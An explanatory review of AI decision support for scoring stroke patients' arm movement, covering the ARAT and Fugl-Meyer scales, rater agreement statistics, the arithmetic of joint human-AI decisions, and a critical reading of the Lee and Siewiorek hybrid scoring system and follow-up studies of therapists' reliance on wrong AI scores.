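# Human-AI decision support in rehabilitation assessment: how it works, whether it helps, and who is responsible

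## How therapists score movement, and what a joint decision with AI means

Rehabilitation assessment means scoring a patient's movement or function to track recovery and plan therapy. The patient has usually had a stroke. About 80% of stroke survivors have some motor deficit, and roughly half have lasting trouble with an arm or hand, according to *Evaluating inter- and intra-rater reliability in assessing upper limb compensatory movements post-stroke* (Sauerzopf, Chavez Panduro and colleagues, 2024). A therapist watches the patient perform set movements, scores each one by a written rule, and uses the scores to decide what the patient should practise next. Since about 2020, researchers have built decision support systems that compute a suggested score from video or body-worn sensors. The clinician then decides whether to accept, correct or reject the suggestion.

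Treatment depends on these scores. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Prediction and Management of Stroke Rehabilitation* (Song, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes rehabilitation as a cycle of assessment, treatment, feedback and adjustment. The first assessment gives a baseline for setting goals, and later ones help the team adjust the difficulty of the tasks, the amount of practice or the goals. Long gaps between assessments can delay those changes.

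### The two scales

The Action Research Arm Test (ARAT) measures what a patient can do with an arm. It has 19 tasks in four groups: six of grasping, four of gripping, six of pinching and three larger movements, such as bringing the hand to the mouth. The patient lifts blocks, pours water from one glass into another, and picks up a ball bearing between finger and thumb. In *Early prediction of upper limb functioning after stroke using clinical bedside assessments*, a task scores 0 if the patient can do no part of it and 1 if she does part of it. It scores 2 if she completes it with abnormal movement or posture, or takes more than five seconds, and 3 if she completes it normally within five seconds. The maximum total is 57. To shorten the test, a 3 on the first task of a group earns full marks for that group, and an early 0 ends the group with no marks. According to *SALGOT*, the protocol of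 a Swedish study of arm recovery, the test takes 5 to 15 minutes.

The Fugl-Meyer Assessment (FMA) measures impairment. It tests movements such as raising the shoulder, straightening the elbow, turning the forearm and opening the hand, more than how the patient uses them on objects. The upper-limb part has 33 items, each scored 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 66 points. The leg part adds up to 34 more points. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write in *Wearable Intelligent Machine Learning Rehabilitation Assessment for Stroke Patients* that a complete assessment takes 30 to 45 minutes, although the physicians in their trial averaged about 21.

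Occupational therapists and physiotherapists do most of this scoring, and physicians some of it. Both scales take training. *Interrater reliability of the Fugl-Meyer Motor assessment in stroke patients* (Wiesner, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) compared a physiotherapist's scores with a physician's. Each had attended a four-hour course at least twice and had used the scale on patients at least 50 times.

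Lack of time is probably why clinics assess less often than therapists would like, but the evidence is indirect. *Use of standardised outcome measures among physiotherapists in French-speaking sub-Saharan Africa* covers 241 physiotherapists in general practice, not only those who treat stroke. Only 27% used standardised measures at every assessment, although 65% agreed that the results help to make treatment more effective. In *Assessment of sensory impairment of the upper limb post-stroke by occupational therapists*, an Australian study of acute care, most therapists tested sensation by non-standardised methods and named lack of time and resources among the barriers. Ahmed and Rikakis (2026), in *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation*, call assessment, rather than the delivery of therapy, the rate-limiting step in much of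 stroke care. They built their system on this premise but did not measure whether it holds.

### Recovered control and compensation

*Upper limb kinematics during the first year after stroke* describes the standard laboratory version of a task in which a patient drinks from a glass. The glass stands 30 cm from the edge of the table, close enough for the patient to reach with the better arm without leaning the trunk. The patient reaches for the glass, grasps it, lifts it to the mouth, takes a sip, puts it back and returns the hand to the table. Someone with good control does most of the reaching by flexing the shoulder and straightening the elbow. Someone who cannot straighten the elbow far enough can still complete the task, but may tip the trunk forward, hitch up the shoulder and swing the upper arm out to the side.

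The second way is compensation, which means completing a task with substitute movements instead of restored control. These movements can be large. In *A RELIABLE AND VALID ASSESSMENT OF UPPER LIMB MOVEMENT QUALITY AFTER STROKE* (Jose, Munoz-Novoa and Alt Murphy, 2024), 25 people with long-standing stroke moved their trunks 12 cm on average while performing this task.

Therapists care about the difference between recovery and compensation because it changes what they should treat. Habitual compensation may hold back the return of normal movement, and Sauerzopf and colleagues link it to changes in muscles and joints that raise the risk of chronic pain. But they also note that compensation can help, because a patient who reaches a goal with the impaired arm is more likely to keep using it. So therapists do not automatically forbid a trunk lean. In *How deep is your recovery?*, Caronni, Amadei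 and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual choice between recovery and compensation is confused, and advise asking how deep the improvement goes. When a patient leans forward to reach a glass, the hand has recovered its accuracy but the elbow has not recovered, so the same movement is recovery at one level and compensation at another.

Neither scale is a good way to answer that question. Sauerzopf and colleagues write that both record whether the patient completes the task and do not separate recovered movement from compensation. This is slightly too strong for the ARAT, on which patients lose a point for abnormal posture. But they lose the same point for slowness, so a patient who leaned last month and this month reaches with a straight back but takes eight seconds scores 2 both times.

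### How far therapists agree

Published reliability looks excellent at first sight. For total scores, it is usually measured with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients rather than from raters or chance; 1 is perfect. In *Reliability and validity of a newly developed Action Research Arm Test*, Sakamoto, Hamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had one occupational therapist test 33 patients in person and another score the videos, and the ICC for the total ARAT score was 0.999. For the FMA, Wiesner and colleagues used videos of 50 patients and obtained an ICC of 0.98 for the total score, 0.98 for the arm part and 0.85 for the leg part.

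These numbers make agreement look closer than it is, for two reasons. An ICC rises when patients differ widely from one another, and the middle half of Sakamoto's patients ranged from 7 to 52 points out of 57. Disagreements on single items can also cancel out in the total score. Wiesner's two raters gave identical scores to a median of 77% of patients per item, and to only 44% on outward rotation of the shoulder. Agreement on single items matters for decision support because much of the software scores one task or movement at a time.

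Percentage agreement has a flaw of its own, which Cohen's kappa corrects. Kappa is agreement between two raters after removing the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The biceps reflex in Wiesner's data shows why the correction is needed. The raters agreed on 49 of 50 patients (98%), but kappa was 0.00 because nearly every patient had the same score. If one rater gives that score to all 50 patients and the other gives it to 49, the agreement expected by chance is also 98%, so the raters did no better than chance. Across all the FMA items, the median kappa was 0.69, using a weighted version that penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

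Sakamoto and colleagues report weighted kappas of at least 0.90 for every ARAT task, but their result for placing a washer over a bolt needs caution. They give a kappa of 0.95 with exact agreement of only 42.4%, and explain the gap by saying that the raters never differed by more than a point. On a scale from 0 to 3, with the weighting they used, kappa would be below 0.9 at that level of agreement even if every disagreement were a single point, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of scores. Perhaps they included the skipped tasks in only one of the calculations.

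Agreement is much weaker when therapists rate compensation directly. Sauerzopf and colleagues asked 22 experienced therapists to watch videos of seven patients drinking and rate compensation on sliders from 0 to 100 for each body part and phase. The ICC between therapists ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 across the five phases, but was only 0.49 for smoothness and 0.40 for coordination between joints. When the therapists rated the same videos again at least two weeks later, the agreement between their own first and second ratings of smoothness was 0.13. All these estimates are very uncertain (the interval for the 0.65 runs from 0.31 to 1). The researchers advise against training software on such ratings unless the therapists first receive specific training and calibration.

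Jose and colleagues found higher agreement with a simpler scale. Two trained raters scored 30 patients on four levels, and weighted kappa in the live session was 0.96 for trunk lean and 0.72 for shoulder movement. Both raters had helped create the scale, so other therapists may not agree as closely. Still, the difference suggests that training and a coarser scale improve agreement considerably.

### What an "accurate" AI agrees with

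Researchers test a scoring system by comparing its output with a reference score, which is the human score, from one therapist or a consensus, that a study treats as correct. An accuracy of 90% means that the output matched the reference on 90 videos in 100, not that the system measured the patient's arm correctly 90 times. Another competent therapist might have given the system's score on some of the ten mismatched videos, and some of the matches may reproduce one therapist's habits. In Ahmed and Rikakis's data, two trained raters gave different ARAT scores on 13.7% of tasks.

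If the software correctly scores a video that the reference therapist got wrong, the study counts this as an error by the software, so no system can appear better than its reference. Using a consensus of several therapists reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people who watch the same two-dimensional video can make the same mistake. Motion capture offers a partly independent check. In Jose's study, the raters' trunk scores correlated at 0.91 with the measured displacement. But someone still has to decide how many centimetres of lean count as compensation.

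Accuracy can also mislead when one answer is much commoner than the other. Suppose that 20 of 100 videos show compensation. A program that never reports compensation is 80% accurate and useless. Researchers therefore often report the F1-score, which combines precision (the share of flagged videos that really show compensation) with recall (the share of compensated videos that the program flags):

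F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that flags 25 videos, 15 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.75 and an F1-score of 0.67. Its accuracy is 85%, only slightly higher than that of the useless program, which has an F1-score of 0. When there are several possible scores, researchers compute an F1-score for each and average them. All of these measures count a program's answer as correct when it matches the reference.

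### From a recording to a score

When a camera records the movement, the software first locates landmarks such as the shoulder, elbow, wrist and fingers in every frame, which turns the video into a set of moving points. It divides the recording into phases (reach, grasp, transport, release), smooths the jitter and fills gaps, for example where a cup hid the fingers. It then uses the cleaned points to compute joint angles, speed, smoothness and how far the trunk moved. A statistical model, which developers have fitted to earlier recordings scored by therapists, converts these measurements into a score. Some models also use the image itself, which makes it harder to explain to a therapist what drove the result. Body-worn sensors replace the first step because they record motion directly.

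Guo and colleagues built a sensor version of the FMA in 2022 and tested it on 120 patients in two Chinese hospitals. Each patient wore motion sensors on the upper arm, forearm, thigh and calf of the affected side, plus a glove with bend sensors in the fingers, and copied 32 movements from a demonstration video. For each movement, the software compared the patient's signal with a standard template using dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes the time axis so that a slow movement can still match a fast one. It then converted the remaining difference into a score from 0 to 100. A regression model used the 32 scores to predict the FMA total a physician would give.

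The machine's totals closely matched the physicians', accounting for 97% of their variation (an R² of 0.97), with an average difference of 0.30 points. Scoring took 13.8 minutes by machine and 21.3 by physician. But the differences had a standard deviation of 4.83 points, so the machine's score for a single patient could easily differ from the physician's by five points and occasionally by nine or more. The paper also does not say whether the patients used to fit the model were separate from those used to test it. If they were the same people, the reported agreement overstates how well the model would score new patients.

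A clinician stood beside each patient for safety but took no part in the scoring, because Guo and colleagues wanted assessment without a physician present. This also meant that nobody could correct the arm scores when a patient compensated by leaning, which a therapist would have seen at once. Guo and colleagues name compensation as a likely source of error in those scores, and the sensors they describe are on the limbs, with none on the trunk.

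### Joint decisions and their arithmetic

Later systems brought the therapist back into the scoring process. A joint decision is the score a clinician settles on after seeing the AI's output. The hope is for complementarity, where the joint decision is more accurate than either the clinician or the AI alone. Liew, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative AI for precision neurorehabilitation*, similarly define collaborative AI as people and machines achieving together what neither can alone. Overreliance (accepting a wrong AI output) and underreliance (rejecting a correct one) both make complementarity harder to achieve.

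A small example shows how much depends on the balance between them. A therapist and an AI each judge 100 videos on a question with two possible answers, such as whether the patient compensated. Alone, the therapist is right on 80 and the AI on 71. Assume that their errors are independent, so that the AI is no more likely to fail on the videos that she finds hard. The expected numbers are then:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
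|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist right | 56.8 | 23.2 | 80 |
| Therapist wrong | 14.2 | 5.8 | 20 |
| Total | 71 | 29 | 100 |

When both are right, or both wrong, they give the same answer and the AI changes nothing. Everything turns on the 37 or so videos where they disagree. On about 14 of these the AI could rescue her from an error, and on about 23 it could spoil a correct judgment. Let *a* be the share of the 14 on which she switches to the AI's answer, and *b* the share of the 23 on which she does so. The expected number of correct joint decisions is

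80 + 14.2*a* − 23.2*b*

This exceeds 80 only if *a*/*b* is greater than 23.2/14.2, or about 1.6. That means she has to follow the AI more than 1.6 times as readily when it is right as when it is wrong, without knowing which it is.

If she gives way in half of all disagreements, whoever is right, the joint score drops to 75.5, which is lower than her score without the software. If she follows the software in 60% of the disagreements where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, the joint score is 81.6, a small gain. If she always followed it when it was right and never when it was wrong, the score would be 94.2. The ratio of *a* to *b* determines whether the software raises or lowers her score, while how often she follows it overall affects only the size of the change. Telling her to trust the software more, or less, will therefore not turn a loss into a gain if *a* and *b* change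 in proportion.

The threshold depends on how much the therapist and the AI differ in accuracy. If their errors are independent, it equals the therapist's odds of being right (here 4 to 1) divided by the AI's (about 2.4 to 1). If they were equally accurate, the threshold would be 1, and any ability to tell good advice from bad would help.

Assuming that the therapist and the AI err independently is generous, because a blurred video or a borderline movement is hard for both. If both were wrong on 12 of the videos instead of 5.8, the AI could correct only 8 of the therapist's errors but could still lead her to change 17 correct judgments, and the threshold would rise to about 2.1. The calculation is more complicated on the ARAT's four-point scale, because the therapist and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. A disagreement may also prompt her to rewatch the video and find that a third score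 is right.

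## A scoring system that therapists can correct

Research on joint human-AI decisions in rehabilitation assessment largely began with Min Hun Lee, Daniel Siewiorek and Asim Smailagic at Carnegie Mellon University, Alexandre Bernardino in Lisbon and Sergi Bermúdez i Badia in Madeira. In 2020 they published a system that suggests scores for arm exercises and shows therapists some of the measurements behind each score. In 2021 they added a way for therapists to change how the system scores a particular patient. Later experiments, including tests of what therapists do when the AI is wrong, use the same patient recordings.

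### What therapists asked for

Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Design and Evaluation of an Intelligent Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation*, began by asking therapists what they lacked. They watched one hour-long therapy session and interviewed nine therapists from five rehabilitation centres, some alone and some in small groups. Six were occupational therapists and three were physiotherapists, with one to 21 years of experience in stroke care. The therapists formally examined each patient only every two or three months, because progress is slow and the examination is long. In the weekly sessions between examinations, they assessed patients by eye. None of the centres used any technology for managing stroke rehabilitation, and one therapist described giving up on a system because setting it up took too much of the session.

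The therapists had no general standard for a normal movement, so they compared the affected arm with what the patient could do with the unaffected one. When unsure, they replayed a video or asked a colleague. They found smoothness hard to judge because each therapist defines it differently. Consistent with this, Sauerzopf and colleagues later measured poor agreement on smoothness.

The interface follows these habits closely. Beside the video, it shows a suggested score and a chart comparing the two arms on three measurements. It also shows still images from the moments those measurements occurred and graphs of how the shoulder, elbow and wrist moved. The suggested score stands in for the colleague's opinion. In their list of requirements, Lee and colleagues describe it as coming from a model calibrated with another therapist, and the model they built did learn from one therapist's scores.

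Two therapists tried the interface before the experiments and could not understand the names of the measurements, so "normalized trajectory distance of spine x" became "leaning trunk to the side". The therapists preferred this wording to the clinical term, lateral spine flexion, because they wanted to discuss the results with patients.

### Three exercises and three judgments

Three of the therapists helped choose the exercises. In one, the patient raises a hand to the mouth as if drinking, which mainly bends the elbow. In another, the patient reaches forward as if to touch a light switch, which raises the arm at the shoulder. In the last, the patient sits and straightens the elbow as if moving a cane forward. For each exercise, a therapist makes three separate judgments by the following guide:

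| Judgment | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of motion | Little or no movement | Less than halfway to the target | Reaches the target |
| Smoothness | Excessive tremor or poor coordination | Some tremor | Smooth |
| Compensation | Noticeable in more than two joints | Noticeable in one joint | None |

The guide doesn't cover every case. Its descriptions of range of motion leave out a patient who gets three quarters of the way to the target, and its descriptions of compensation leave out one who compensates with exactly two joints. Therapists had to decide for themselves how to score such cases, which may explain some of their disagreements. The 2021 version of the system reduces each judgment to two labels, normal (1) and abnormal (0).

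Fifteen stroke patients and 11 healthy people performed the exercises in front of a Kinect v2, a Microsoft depth camera that locates a person's joints without markers on the body. Each patient did every exercise ten times with each arm, and each healthy participant did it 15 times with the dominant arm. This produced 465 recordings per exercise, only 150 of which show an affected arm.

The patients averaged 37 points out of 66 on the arm part of the FMA, but few were near that average. Four scored 65 or 66, so they had almost no measurable impairment, and six scored 21 or less. Only five fell in between, where a therapist would probably find the judgments hardest.

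An earlier study of the same recordings, *Learning to Assess the Quality of Stroke Rehabilitation Exercises* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2019), found that the sum of the computed exercise scores tracked patients' FMA scores very closely (R² = 0.95). The wide spread of patients raises R², as it does an ICC. The result is good evidence that the software can tell severe impairment from mild, but much weaker evidence that it would detect a few points of improvement in one patient.

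Two occupational therapists labelled the recordings separately, without seeing the system's analysis, and their agreement was 0.69 (kappa). One of them, who had six years of experience in stroke rehabilitation, supplied the reference scores for all the work that follows. That therapist had already examined the patients with the FMA, so some of the labels may reflect what the therapist learned then as well as what the videos show.

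### Choosing which measurements to use

The software computes many measurements from the joint positions. For range of motion, these include the angles of the elbow and shoulder and the distance from wrist to head. For smoothness, it computes speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), and for compensation, the tilt of the spine and how far the head, spine and shoulder move from where they started. It then summarises each measurement over the whole movement by its maximum, minimum, range, average and standard deviation, which produces more numbers than anyone could read for every patient.

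Conventional methods pick one short list of measurements and use it for everyone. Lee and colleagues wanted a list for each movement, because one patient may compensate by rotating the trunk and another by leaning back. They therefore treated the choice as a sequential decision problem (formally, a Markov decision process). The program starts with no measurements. At each step it either uncovers one more or stops and gives a label. Every measurement it uncovers costs 0.01, a wrong label costs 1, and a right label costs nothing. If the program stops after *k* measurements, its expected total is

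−0.01*k* − (chance of a wrong label)

Suppose the program has uncovered three measurements and would be wrong 20% of the time if it chose a label now, for a total score of −0.23. It should uncover a fourth if doing so would cut the risk of error to 15%, because the score would rise to −0.19. It should stop if the fourth would cut the risk only to 19.5%, because the score would fall to −0.235. A single further measurement is worth uncovering only if it lowers the risk of error by more than one percentage point. Raising the penalty for each measurement would give therapists shorter lists but more wrong labels.

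These risks are not known in advance, so a neural network learns to estimate them from labelled recordings. At each step, the network estimates the total reward that will follow each available action. During training, the software compares each estimate with the reward that came next plus the network's estimate for the following step, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. A second set of inputs marks which measurements the program has already uncovered, so that the network can distinguish a value of zero from a measurement not yet uncovered.

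For each judgment, the interface shows at most three of the chosen measurements, ranked by information gain (how much a measurement reduces uncertainty about the label). This feature explanation can be incomplete, because if the program used eight measurements, the therapist sees only the top three.

### Rules from therapists and the hybrid score

The two therapists who labelled the recordings also explained in interviews how they judge a movement. The researchers turned these answers into 15 rules, which *Towards Efficient Annotations for a Human-AI Collaborative, Clinical Decision Support System* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2022) lists. Each exercise has one rule for range of motion. In the drinking exercise, for example, the wrist must rise above the top of the spine. Three rules for smoothness limit how often the wrist's acceleration changes direction along each axis. The other nine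 rules, for compensation, require the head, spine and shoulder each to stay within 15% of their starting position along each axis.

To turn the rules into a number, the software divides the measured value by the rule's threshold, caps the result at 1, and averages over the rules that apply:

rule score = average of min(measured value / threshold, 1)

This suits a rule that sets a minimum amount of movement. But 12 of the 15 rules set a maximum, and for those the published formula would give full marks to a patient who leans too far. The software presumably inverts the ratio for these rules, though neither paper that prints the formula describes this step.

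Averaging can also hide a serious failure. *A Human-AI Collaborative Approach for Clinical Decision Making on Rehabilitation Assessment* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient whose affected arm scored 0.30 for target position, against 0.88 for the unaffected arm. The two arms were almost equal on the other two measurements displayed (1.00 against 0.95 for elbow flexion, and 0.68 against 0.71 for the elbow's path towards the head). If a therapist made all three into rules, with the unaffected arm as the threshold, the rule score would be the average of 0.34, 1 and 0.96, which is a high 0.77 even though the arm fell far short of the target.

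The hybrid model combines the neural network's output with the rule score. It weights each by its F1-score against the reference therapist:

hybrid score = (F1 of network × network output + F1 of rules × rule score) / (F1 of network + F1 of rules)

Suppose the network has an F1-score of 0.81 and gives a movement 0.4, while the rules have an F1-score of 0.58 and give it 0.7. The network's weight is 0.81/1.39, or 0.58, and the rules' weight is 0.42. The hybrid score is 0.58 × 0.4 + 0.42 × 0.7, or about 0.53. If scores below 0.5 count as abnormal, the movement is abnormal by the network's score but normal by the hybrid score. The hybrid score would be abnormal only if the network's score were below about 0.36. This weighting gives the rules a large share, about two fifths, even though they match the reference much less often than the network does.

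### How closely the models matched the reference therapist

The team trained the models on the healthy participants and 14 of the patients, tested them on the remaining patient's affected arm, and repeated this until every patient had been the test case. This is a sound way to estimate how a model will do on someone new. However, the team tried many network sizes and learning rates and kept the ones with the best F1-scores in this same procedure, so the networks' results are probably a little too high.

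| Scorer | Average F1-score against the reference therapist |
|---|---|
| The 15 rules | 0.58 |
| Model using one fixed list of measurements | 0.69 |
| Support vector machine, the best of the simpler models | 0.72 |
| The other therapist who labelled the recordings | 0.76 |
| Neural network, measurements chosen for each movement | 0.81 |
| Neural network, all measurements | 0.83 |
| Hybrid of the rules and the 0.81 network | 0.83 |

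Choosing measurements for each movement worked clearly better than using the fixed list. It scored about 0.016 lower than using every measurement, which seems acceptable for an explanation short enough to read. The network that scored 0.81 agreed with the reference therapist slightly more than the other therapist did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The rules' low score is more surprising, because the reference therapist was one of the two people who supplied them. The rules this therapist described in an interview reproduced the therapist's own scores rather badly. Evidently, either experienced therapists use more than they can put into a rule, or the rules need different thresholds for different patients.

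Adding the rules to a neural network made no significant difference. The hybrid in the table scored 0.02 higher than its network alone. When Lee and colleagues combined the same rules with the 0.83 network for the 2022 paper, the score fell to 0.79. They kept the rules because therapists can read and change them, which they can't do with a neural network's weights.

### Seven therapists score with and without the system

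The first experiment tested whether the display changes how therapists score. Seven therapists from four centres took part, not including the two who had labelled the recordings. Each scored 45 videos, 15 with each of three interfaces. One interface showed only the video, another added the suggested scores, and the full version also had the measurements, images and graphs. The reference therapist had divided the patients into three groups of similar ability, and the researchers randomised the order of the interfaces and which patient group was paired with each interface. The 2020 and 2021 papers both report this experiment, with identical figures, so it counts as one piece of evidence.

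The outcome was agreement among the therapists, expressed as an F1-score. Either of two raters can count as the reference, because swapping them only swaps precision and recall. Agreement was 0.66 with the video alone, 0.69 with suggested scores and 0.71 with the full analysis. Agreement with the full analysis was significantly higher than with the video alone (p < 0.01), but not significantly higher than with the suggested scores (p = 0.187). A gap at least as large as the latter would turn up nearly one time in five if the full analysis added nothing to the suggested scores.

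Lee and colleagues nevertheless credit the analysis with improving agreement, because the full version beat the video at p < 0.01 while the suggested scores alone beat it only at p < 0.10. Those different p-values do not show that the full version reliably differs from the scores alone, which requires comparing the two directly. The experiment does not establish a benefit from the analysis, though with seven therapists it could easily have missed a real one.

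More importantly, therapists can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong about a video that four of the seven therapists would score correctly on their own. If all seven accept the AI's score, they agree perfectly and are all wrong. A suggestion that everyone sees tends to pull scores together whether or not it is right. Lee and colleagues had reference scores for these patients, so they could have counted how often therapists were right with each interface and how often they followed a wrong suggestion. They report neither, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether therapists and the AI together were more accurate than either alone.

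The system did not save time. Therapists spent an average of 98 seconds on an assessment with the full version and 79 seconds with the video alone, although the difference was not significant. With the full version, they spent less time watching the video (47 seconds rather than 79), and the number of playbacks and similar actions fell from 6.5 to 4.3. With scores alone, that number rose to 10.2, perhaps because therapists had no other way to check a score than to go back to the video. *Opportunities of a Machine Learning-based Decision Support System for Stroke Rehabilitation Assessment* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reported the drop in viewing time as significant, but the published analysis does not.

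One therapist described relying more on the analysis as the session went on and searching the video less. This may be efficient when the measurements capture the problem, but if they miss it, the therapist can notice it only by watching the video.

Six of the seven therapists preferred the full version to the video alone, most of them strongly, and one strongly preferred the video. On a seven-point scale, they rated their intention to use the full version at 5.4, against 4.1 for the video, and their effort at 2.7, against 3.9. They liked suggested scores less when they came without an explanation, rating them 4.6 for usefulness and 3.8 for trust. Both ratings were lower than for the video alone, though these differences could be due to chance.

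The interviews are the best reason to think the analysis might help. Therapists noticed that the suggested scores were usually right on range of motion and less reliable on compensation, and some began to check the compensation scores more carefully. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, they were trying to follow the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. One therapist saw that a score was wrong because the patient was leaning to the side, which was not on the list of measurements, and asked whether the system could learn to include it.

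### Five therapists correct the system

The 2021 version lets a therapist look at a patient's measurements and add one as a rule, remove one, or change its threshold. To set a new threshold, the therapist types a number or uses the value from the patient's unaffected arm. The changes apply to that patient's rules and don't alter the neural network. The hybrid score changes because the rule score and its weight have changed.

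Five therapists tried this in 30-minute sessions. One was the second labeller, and the other four had taken part in the scoring experiment. Each worked on a different three of the 15 patients and was asked to make the system's scores as accurate as possible. They made about nine changes per patient, mostly adding measurements (an average of 7.3 additions, 1.1 new thresholds and 0.3 removals).

After the changes, the rules' F1-score against the reference therapist rose from 0.58 to 0.76. The hybrid model's score rose from 0.8305 to 0.9116, also a significant gain (p < 0.01).

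The abstract of the 2021 paper gives the starting point as 0.8377 instead. This appears to be the score of the neural network with all measurements, not the hybrid before tuning, because the paper elsewhere puts the tuned hybrid 0.0739 above that network, and 0.9116 minus 0.0739 is 0.8377. *Interactive hybrid approach to combine machine and human intelligence for personalized rehabilitation*, another paper on the method by Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, gives 0.8279 as the start and the same 0.9116 as the end. The network's score also differs from paper to paper. The gain is about 0.07 or 0.08 from any of the three starting figures, but the like-for-like comparison starts from 0.8305.

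### Whether the gain would hold for a new patient

A more serious doubt arises because the interface showed therapists, as they worked, how adding each measurement would change the system's performance. The published example reads "Including Max. Target Position will increase the performance (17%)". Performance here means agreement with the reference therapist, so the software needed the reference scores to calculate the 17%.

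Lee and colleagues do not specify whose scores the display used. Scores from other patients would have been a legitimate hint about which measurements tend to matter. But if the scores belonged to the patient on the screen, the therapists could see the answers when they chose changes, and the researchers then measured the result against the same answers. The paper does not describe any patients or recordings held out from tuning. The separation of training and test patients protects the earlier results but would not help here, because the therapists tuned the rules for the test patients.

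The result makes the second possibility more likely. None of the five therapists was the reference therapist, and the one who had labelled the same recordings matched the reference at only 0.76 (or 0.79, going by the differences reported in 2021). Yet their corrections brought the hybrid to 0.91. If they had relied only on their own judgment, the system would probably have moved towards their own scores, and it is hard to see why it would end up so much closer to the reference therapist than another therapist gets. A display that steered them towards the reference scores would explain this. Part of the gain could instead come from therapists agreeing more on which measurements matter than on the final score.

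The small number of recordings would make the problem worse. Each patient has only ten recordings of the affected arm per exercise, and most of them probably have the same label, since someone who leans on one attempt usually leans on the next. Suppose a therapist tries nine changes of no real value, each with a one in four chance of gaining a match by luck and a one in four chance of losing one. If the therapist kept all nine, the expected score would not change, but keeping only those that the display marks as improvements would raise it by about two matches out of ten.

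The team could have run a cleaner test by hiding the performance figure, or by letting therapists tune the system on some of a patient's recordings and measuring the result on others from a later day. They also had the second labeller's scores, and could have checked whether tuning brought the system closer to that therapist's scores as well or only to the reference.

Correction may still be useful. Taking thresholds from a patient's good arm needs no reference scores, copies what therapists already do, and may well improve on rules that treat everyone alike. But 0.91 is probably too high an estimate for a patient whom nobody has scored yet. A clinic would have no reference scores for that patient, so the display could not show a 17% gain unless the therapist first scored some movements by hand. The system would then learn to reproduce that therapist's scores. This could make her more consistent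 from month to month, but it would no longer give her the colleague's opinion that the therapists in the interviews had asked for.

Lee and colleagues point out that the tuned hybrid agrees with the reference labels more closely than therapists agree with each other. But those labels came from one therapist, so the result shows only that the system matches that therapist more closely than a colleague does. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and call for tests with several therapists. No one scored patients with the tuned system's help, so the study could not compare joint decisions with those of the therapist or the system alone.

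### Using the rules to save labelling

Training a network requires a therapist to label hundreds of recordings. In the 2022 follow-up, Lee and colleagues asked whether the rules could also do part of this work. The rules first label every recording, and the software flags the labels that have low confidence scores. Therapists then review and correct the output, and the network trains on the resulting mix of rule-generated and corrected labels.

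The same five therapists changed an average of 141 of the 465 labels. A network trained on the resulting mix of changed and unchanged labels reached an F1-score of 0.836 against the reference therapist, compared with 0.828 for a network trained only on the reference therapist's labels. In another round, a hybrid model picked out the doubtful cases and the second labeller's scores replaced an average of 103 labels, which gave an F1-score of 0.811. None of the differences was significant, and Lee and colleagues conclude that 22–33% of the labels are enough, although 141 of 465 is 30%, not 33%.

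The result is promising because the rules alone match the reference so poorly, but the saving may be smaller than it looks. The figure of 141 includes only the labels that changed, although reviewing a label takes time even if the therapist leaves it alone. The total of 465 also equals the number of recordings of one exercise, including those of healthy people and patients' good arms. If the total covers those recordings, about two thirds of the labels are for arms where "normal" is usually right without any review.

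The method also depends on the rules giving low scores where their labels are likely to be wrong. Lee and colleagues treat the rule score as a confidence score but caution that such scores may be poorly calibrated, meaning that they may not match how often the label is right. The rules averaged 0.77 for the patient whose arm fell far short of the target, which shows how this could happen. A wrong label with a fairly high score like that would not reach the top of a therapist's list.

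*Research Statement* (Lee, 2026) describes a later use of the hybrid approach in a robot that coaches stroke patients as they exercise. The robot uses the approach to monitor patients, adjusts to each new patient's movements, and gives corrections by speech, images and gestures.

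## What therapists do when the AI is wrong

The 2020 and 2021 papers did not report how often therapists accepted a wrong score from the AI. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) tested this, and whether a different kind of explanation would help people reject the AI's wrong scores. The participants were seven therapists, who averaged almost 13 years in stroke rehabilitation, and ten university students with no experience in it. Participants scored each video alone, saw the AI's score with an explanation, and then kept or changed their own score.

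### What the two explanations look like

The videos showed the same 15 patients as the earlier studies, doing only the drinking exercise. Participants judged range of motion and compensation on the same 0-to-2 scale as before, and a single therapist again provided the reference scores.

The AI gave one patient a score of 2 for range of motion, meaning that the hand reached the mouth. The feature explanation lists the three measurements that contributed most to this score, as estimated by a program called SHAP: how far the upper arm lifted out to the side, how much the elbow's angle changed, and how far the arm rose forwards. As in the earlier system, a chart compares the two arms on all three measurements.

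The counterfactual explanation adds text to the chart describing what would change the score. For this patient, the score would drop from 2 to 0 if the sideways lift fell to 0.65 and the elbow's range to 0.19 (these values are not in degrees). A program called DiCE finds such changes by trying many altered versions of the patient's measurements and keeping those that change the score but stay close to the original. Lee and Chew let it alter only the most influential measurements, and only within a range taken from the patient's normal movements, so that it would not propose impossible movements.

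The researchers expected a therapist to use the feature chart mainly to find support for a score, and the counterfactual to think about how the score could have been different. In the example, she learns that the model treats a wide sideways lift as a sign of full range. Patients also swing the arm out to compensate, so she might recheck the video to see whether the hand reached the mouth. But a counterfactual only describes the model, and DiCE can produce one as easily for a correct score as for a wrong one. The therapist still has to use her own knowledge to judge whether the score is correct.

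### An AI that was wrong five times in eight

Participants scored eight cases with feature explanations alone and eight with counterfactuals added, and the order of the two conditions was random. Lee and Chew included three correct AI outputs and five wrong ones in each condition. The wrong outputs were real mistakes by a trained model, but the model is wrong much less often than it was in the study. Its F1-score in testing was 0.93 for range of motion and 0.79 for compensation.

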